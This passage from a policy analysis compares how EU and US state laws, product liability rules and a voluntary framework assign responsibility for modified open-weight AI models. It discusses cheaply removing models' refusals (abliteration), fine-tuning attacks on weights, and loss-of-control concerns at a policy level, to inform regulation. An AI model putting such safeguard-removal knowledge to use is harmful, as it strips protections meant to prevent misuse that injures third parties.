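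The high limit also protects small companies. The European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A rule that caught every fine-tuning run would apply to university groups adapting a model to a language with few speakers, and to shops training one on old customer-service conversations. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could hardly read the paperwork from all of them.

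Few modifications met the criterion when the Commission published it. The guidelines describe it as mainly forward-looking, because modifiers may use more computing power in future. Z.ai's heavy further training of GLM-5.3 lends this some support. If outside companies train as heavily as the leading developers do, more of them will meet the criterion.

A modifier that uses a lot of compute has probably used a lot of data too, which matters for the Act's rules on copyright and on the public summary of training content. But compute is a poor measure of whether a model has become more dangerous, as the experiments on removing refusals show.

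### Cheap modifications and scaffolds

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, criticised the guidelines on this point in April 2026. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), he argues that the most dangerous modifications are those that remove safeguards, and that these need too little compute to reach any threshold for a significant modification. He calls this a "regulatory blind spot". Scaffolds also fall below any such threshold, because building one uses no training compute.

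Gomes would rather have controls in the computer chips that train and run models, such as a way for a chip to prove what work it has done, than government restrictions on open-weight models. He points out that fine-tuning through a developer's own service can also remove a closed model's safeguards, so keeping weights private would solve only part of the problem. He adds that restrictions would fall hardest on countries that can't train their own models, and might push their users towards unsupervised channels. His point about fine-tuning services is weaker than it looks, since the owner of a service can at least check what its customers do, but his arithmetic about the threshold is right.

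Modifications that use little compute may still fall under the rule, because the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model might well change its systemic risk, and the guidelines say that case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. The Commission could try to treat someone who published a frontier model with its refusals removed as the provider of that model. But its published answers say that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one-third, so pursuing someone far below that level would sacrifice much of the certainty the Commission was trying to create. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

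The guidelines also partly answer Gomes. They make whoever carries out a large modification responsible because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how so much extra training will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should consider them in its own assessment. Removing refusals is one of the most foreseeable modifications. For models with systemic risk, the EU's approach is therefore close to SB 1047's. The original developer is responsible for preparing for cheap modifications, and whoever makes them has no duties as a provider.

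Two gaps remain. First, if the original model is not a systemic-risk model, neither its provider nor anyone else has a duty under these rules to assess such dangers. Many of the modified models on Hugging Face come from models with about 8 billion parameters, which are usually trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. Second, the original developer's preparation does not restrain the person who publishes the modified copy. That person may still face other laws, including product liability if they supply the model commercially.

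### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

An alternative to counting operations is to test whether the model behaves differently. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of direct measurement in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but the views are their own.

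They prefer to compare capability profiles. An evaluator gives each model a score for its level in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's levels and b₁ to b₄ are the modified model's. If the levels change from 5, 4, 3 and 4 to 5, 4, 4 and 6, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If the distance exceeded some limit, the modified model would count as new. An advantage of adding the differences is that several small modifications in the same direction add up to the same distance as one large one.

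Another approach compares the two models' answers to individual questions. Two models that are both usually right will often agree, so the measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If both models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, unrelated models would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If the models actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A value of 1 would mean the models always make the same choice with complete confidence. This method can detect a narrow change that the broad profile would miss, but the result depends heavily on which questions are chosen.

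Pacchiardi and colleagues do not say how large a difference should make a model new, because they regard that as a policy decision. They recognise that such tests could be a burden, so they suggest experiments on common kinds of modification to see whether simple facts, such as the amount of data or computing used, predict the change in behaviour. Regulators could then use the results to write a rule that is easier to apply. The experiments would at least show whether one-third is a sensible figure.

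The preferred measure would probably miss the modifications that worry Gomes. Abliteration barely changes most models' capabilities, so the distance between the two profiles would be close to zero. The researchers recognize in general terms that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, may change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest adding propensities to the profile in future work. Comparing individual answers to harmful requests might work better, but the standard version of that method needs multiple-choice questions, and refusals appear mostly in written replies. FAR.AI's safety gap, which includes how often a model complies with dangerous requests, is closer to what is needed.

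A behavioural test of this kind would not cover scaffolds either. Pacchiardi and colleagues class scaffolds, better prompts and tools as changes to the system around a model, not the model itself. They class steering a model's internal activity while it runs the same way. Under this classification, suppressing the refusal direction each time the model runs does not modify the model, but writing the same suppression into the weights does, even though the two versions behave almost identically.

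Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid legal test in which computing is only one part. A hybrid test could keep the one-third figure for large training runs and add a short list of modifications that count however little computing they use, such as deliberately removing a systemic-risk model's safeguards and publishing the result. This would spare the university group and the shop, but it would be hard to enforce against anonymous modifiers.

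### What original providers should test

Since the EU leaves responsibility for most modifications with the original developer, it matters how seriously that developer tests for them. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, explains in more detail how to do this. The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

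The chapter deals with scaffolds and fine-tuning mainly through its rules on elicitation. Companies that sign the code should try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities that they don't underestimate them, for example by improving its scaffold and tools, giving it more computing power per task, or fine-tuning it. Their effort should at least match what a realistic malicious user could do, and their tests should reflect the tools the model will have in ordinary use. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss is a good example of this kind of test, and Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 shows what can go wrong when a test falls short of it.

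Under the code, safeguards should also withstand attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to release the model. A company with a closed model can try to meet this standard by checking customers' training data and testing the fine-tuned models. Williams and colleagues suggest further measures, such as vetting customers before allowing large modifications and telling them how much they can change the model before it falls outside the range the developer has tested.

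None of this works once the weights are public, so a developer of an open-weight model can meet the code's standard only by showing that the model would be acceptably safe even with its refusals removed. It might filter hazardous material out of the training data, or test a copy without refusals and find that it adds little to existing dangers. If neither is possible, the code gives the developer a reason to keep the weights private.

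### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

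Under draft procedural rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This could matter for modified models, because tracing a harm to a particular modification may take years.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the Commission's new powers. That power is of little use against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

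There is no clear sign that the Commission has changed the one-third test since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions 2026 guidelines on general-purpose models, but the reference to 2026 is probably an error. It gives two different dates for the guidelines and describes the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 version.

The high-risk rules have changed more. In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and postpones many of its deadlines. Duties for systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. According to Mayer Brown, systems already in service by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (The position of public authorities is less clear.) A company could therefore keep an old hiring system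 outside the rules by avoiding significant design changes, even ones that would make it fairer or more accurate.

Draft guidelines from May 2026 also affect who becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If a company advertises its system as suitable for almost anything and does not rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the company would be the high-risk provider from the start. Makers of general-purpose chatbots therefore have a strong reason to exclude hiring and similar uses in their terms, which would leave the responsibility with any customer who uses the chatbot for those purposes anyway.

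The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers selling a system for that purpose, selling one without reasonable measures to prevent it, and using one to make such images. It applies regardless of how much computing anyone used, so it can cover a "nudifying" app built on an image model that someone fine-tuned at home. It is less clear whether it covers someone who only uploads the fine-tuned weights, because the ban is on AI systems and the Act treats a model as one component of a system.

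## Later state laws, product liability and voluntary frameworks

A year after Newsom's veto, California adopted a narrower law, and New York and Illinois then copied much of its wording. All three laws mainly require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. None has anything like SB 1047's rules on derivatives, so it is often unclear who is responsible for a modified model. Europe's revised product liability rules, by contrast, can make a modifier pay compensation however little computing power it used.

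### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes this total as cumulative, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run.

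It is less clear who is then responsible. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26, so the result looks like a frontier model. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained such a model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. Neither company used that much on its own, so on this reading neither is a frontier developer, even though the law covers their model.

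The alternative is to count the first company's computing toward the second company's total. That closes the gap, but anyone who spent $3 fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 would become a frontier developer. The Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which favours counting only the modifier's own computing, but the text does not settle the question. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which discusses the same wording in New York's law, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

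For most modifiers the answer makes little practical difference, because the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. A smaller frontier developer only has to provide a short report on each model (covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses), report serious incidents, and be honest about catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers.

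The revenue threshold, however, counts all of a company's income, not just what it earns from AI. If the computing used to train the original model counted toward a modifier's total, a large supermarket chain that fine-tuned a frontier model on its customer-service conversations would owe the same duties as OpenAI, which is another reason to doubt that reading.

SB 53 gives the original developer some responsibility for what outsiders do with its model. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the developer's actions will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those actions include making a model available for others to modify or combine with other software, so a large developer that publishes weights should consider altered copies in its risk assessments. But the developer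 sets its own danger thresholds, and the law doesn't require it to test a copy with the refusals removed. The state can penalise it for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it, but not just for releasing a dangerous model.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that an altered copy caused one. Critical safety incidents include "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that causes death or injury. If a licence lets anyone modify the weights, removing the model's refusals is presumably authorised, so the resulting harm would count as an incident only if it met the much higher bar for catastrophic risk.

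A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as light-touch. The Legislature also acknowledged Newsom's earlier objection, accepting that models made by smaller companies or models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### New York and Illinois

New York first passed a stricter law. An early draft from the New York State Senate required developers to explain how they tested for dangers from outsiders modifying a model, combining it with other software or using it to create another model. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered distillation. According to JD Supra, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the distilled model's computing costs exceeded $5 million.

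In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that replaced most of this with California's wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, now counts fine-tuning towards the threshold the same way SB 53 does and no longer mentions distillation. A company that trains a small model on a frontier model's outputs is therefore outside the law unless the small model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

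As Cooley explains, the old distillation rule would have applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing in total, so a start-up that spent $6 million on a single distilled model would have been exempt. The rule also would not have covered distillation that costs very little.

The final RAISE Act adds a provision that lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. This preserves a defence for a company that trained a model someone else later altered, but it doesn't make the modifier liable.

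Illinois came closer to settling who is responsible for modified models. On 19 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) with two sentences on the subject. The first excluded the original developer from the definition of a frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". The second treated that unaffiliated person as a frontier developer if they met the definition for that version. Two days later she filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which deleted both sentences.

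The deletion was probably wise because the first sentence, read literally, would have released a developer from the law as soon as someone else uploaded an altered copy of its model. Lawmakers could have fixed this by limiting the exclusion to the altered copy. The final version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, leaves the matter open. Like the RAISE Act, it counts the computing used for fine-tuning and has no rule on distillation. Its definition of a frontier developer also omits California's phrase about the computing that "the person has used", which makes it slightly easier to argue that someone who modifies a model inherits the original developer's computing total.

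Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template. The main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following the company's own framework, so they will look at modified copies of its models only if the framework covers them.

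### Europe's product liability rules

None of the three state laws gives a person injured by a modified model a new right to compensation. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product, including software that customers only use online. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was at fault.

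The directive treats AI developers as manufacturers. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, also becomes a manufacturer. Where product-safety law has its own test of a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that test applies. Otherwise the modification must do two things:

- change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee
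- create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk

Neither condition depends on how much computing power the modification used. A company that spent a few dollars abliterating a model (removing its refusals) and sold access to it could therefore become its manufacturer. But the company could point to the word "foresee" and argue that the change was foreseen, and so not substantial, because a careful developer will have considered in its risk assessment that people might remove the refusals.

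The directive is most useful for accidents. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model into an agent that tidies home computers, and the training causes the agent to delete a customer's family photographs by mistake, the customer can claim the cost of recovering them even if the company took reasonable care. Claims over harmful advice from a chatbot are harder, because the directive does not treat information as a product.

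The directive does not cover much of the harm described earlier. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or violations of privacy by themselves. A victim of an AI-assisted investment scam would therefore have no claim under it, and a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image would need to show further harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

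Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model to a public repository will usually be exempt, and if a company builds that model into a product, only the company is liable for the model's defects. A business that gives its weights away is less certain to be exempt. Supplying something for free can still be commercial, as with a promotional giveaway, and a company may publish weights to attract customers to its paid services. The exemption also covers software whose source code is public and which anyone may freely modify and share, so it may not apply to a model released under a restrictive licence or without its training code.

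### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Voluntary guidance can address modification more directly than these laws do. In November 2026, the safety consultancy Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for developers who release powerful models openly. The framework advises them to judge an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced outsider could do with it, because an open release cannot be reversed, while a closed model can still be opened later.

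This means simulating attacks on the weights before release, including fine-tuning, direct editing, merging with other models and distillation. Auditors should have full access to the weights. The danger threshold should be lower than for a closed model, because a release reaches everyone from ordinary users to professional teams.

Tse and colleagues place a model in one of three zones by weighing four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The risk becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed the fourth. The framework gives no way to score these factors, so two developers could apply it in good faith to the same model and disagree.

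| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies without safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

Developers should filter hazardous material out of the data before training and estimate the model's safety gap, meaning how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards. They should test again whenever the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release change materially. After release, they should monitor altered copies on public sites, share warnings with other developers, and treat any abuse they see on their own paid services as a clue to how people are using the downloaded weights. Tse and colleagues accept that, even with these steps,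 developers can't see as much of how their model is used as the developer of a closed model can.

The yellow zone is the weakest part of the framework. Access limits work only until the developer publishes the weights, and a staged release usually ends with publication. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because security partners tested it first, but they do not report its zone or its results in their own worst-case tests. The green zone requires that even an uncensored copy be broadly acceptable. Z.ai would need strong evidence to put GLM-5.3 there, because the model writes exploits well and Anthropic removed its refusals cheaply. The framework is voluntary and one of its two sponsors sells the models it covers, so publishing the assessment of GLM-5.3 would be a good test of how seriously Z.ai takes the framework.

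The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. The experiments on emergent misalignment give some reason to doubt this, although they don't show that any fine-tuned model has escaped control.

### Three modifications compared

Suppose a large company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. One person removes the model's refusals for a few thousand dollars and posts the modified model. A second company fine-tunes the original model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a third company builds a scaffold that leads to serious harm. The table shows who would be responsible under each set of rules. Ordinary criminal and civil law also applies.

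| Rules | Cheap safeguard removal | Large fine-tune | Harmful scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original developer | Modifier | Original developer |
| EU AI Act | Original developer, which must assess the risk | Modifier, having used more than a third of the original computing | Original developer for the model; scaffold builder if the use is high-risk |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Original developer, for its own risk assessments and disclosures | Unclear, because the modifier's own computing is below 10^26 | Original developer, if the model materially contributes to a catastrophic risk |
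| EU product liability | Modifier, but only if supplying the copy commercially | Modifier, if the change is substantial | Company that sells the product; perhaps also the model's developer if the model was defective |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai (voluntary) | Original developer before release; open question afterwards | Both, each with its own safety process | Both, each with its own safety process |

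"Responsible" means different things in different rows. Under product liability it means compensating a victim, while under the AI Act and the state laws it mostly means testing and paperwork, so a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still owe compensation in Europe.

Only product liability holds the person who cheaply removes a model's safeguards responsible, and it exempts the hobbyists who do much of this work. The state laws are weakest on large fine-tunes. The second company would spend tens of millions of dollars on its training run, and both SB 1047 and the AI Act would make the company responsible for the result, but it might have no obligations under the state laws.

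### Who should carry the duty?

Responsibility naturally starts with the original developers, because only they can act before anyone downloads the model. The main objection is that they can't test for abilities that outsiders have yet to add. If developers were liable for those abilities too, their safest course would be never to publish weights. This is a strong argument against unlimited liability, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to test a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

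Modifiers choose the change and often hold the only data that could reveal its effects. But a legal duty on them would mostly bind honest businesses, since someone who strips a model's safeguards under a false name will not file a safety report. A sensible compromise would be to require a basic safety test only from companies that sell modified models, and to exempt private experiments. That would at least address accidents, which these safety laws mostly neglect.

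Hosting platforms are attractive to regulators because there are few of them. Tse and colleagues suggest that identity checks and monitoring should shift to the platforms and to companies that run the models, since the original developer no longer controls access. But a platform would have to judge thousands of models that are useful to both attackers and defenders, and Hugging Face has removed models inconsistently, which suggests that this is hard even for a well-resourced site. Strict rules would also push some models to less careful hosts. That would still keep them from some casual users, but it would hardly slow a criminal group.

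The remaining option is to punish the end user who causes the harm, as the California Chamber of Commerce wanted in 2024. This leaves researchers and businesses free to modify models as they like, and it matches the common intuition that a criminal is more to blame than the maker of his tools. It may be enough for ordinary fraud if the police can find the offender. But a model running on a private computer leaves few traces, many offenders live abroad, and some work for governments that will not hand them over. Punishment also comes after the harm, and no individual could compensate the victims of an attack that killed dozens of people or caused a billion dollars of damage.
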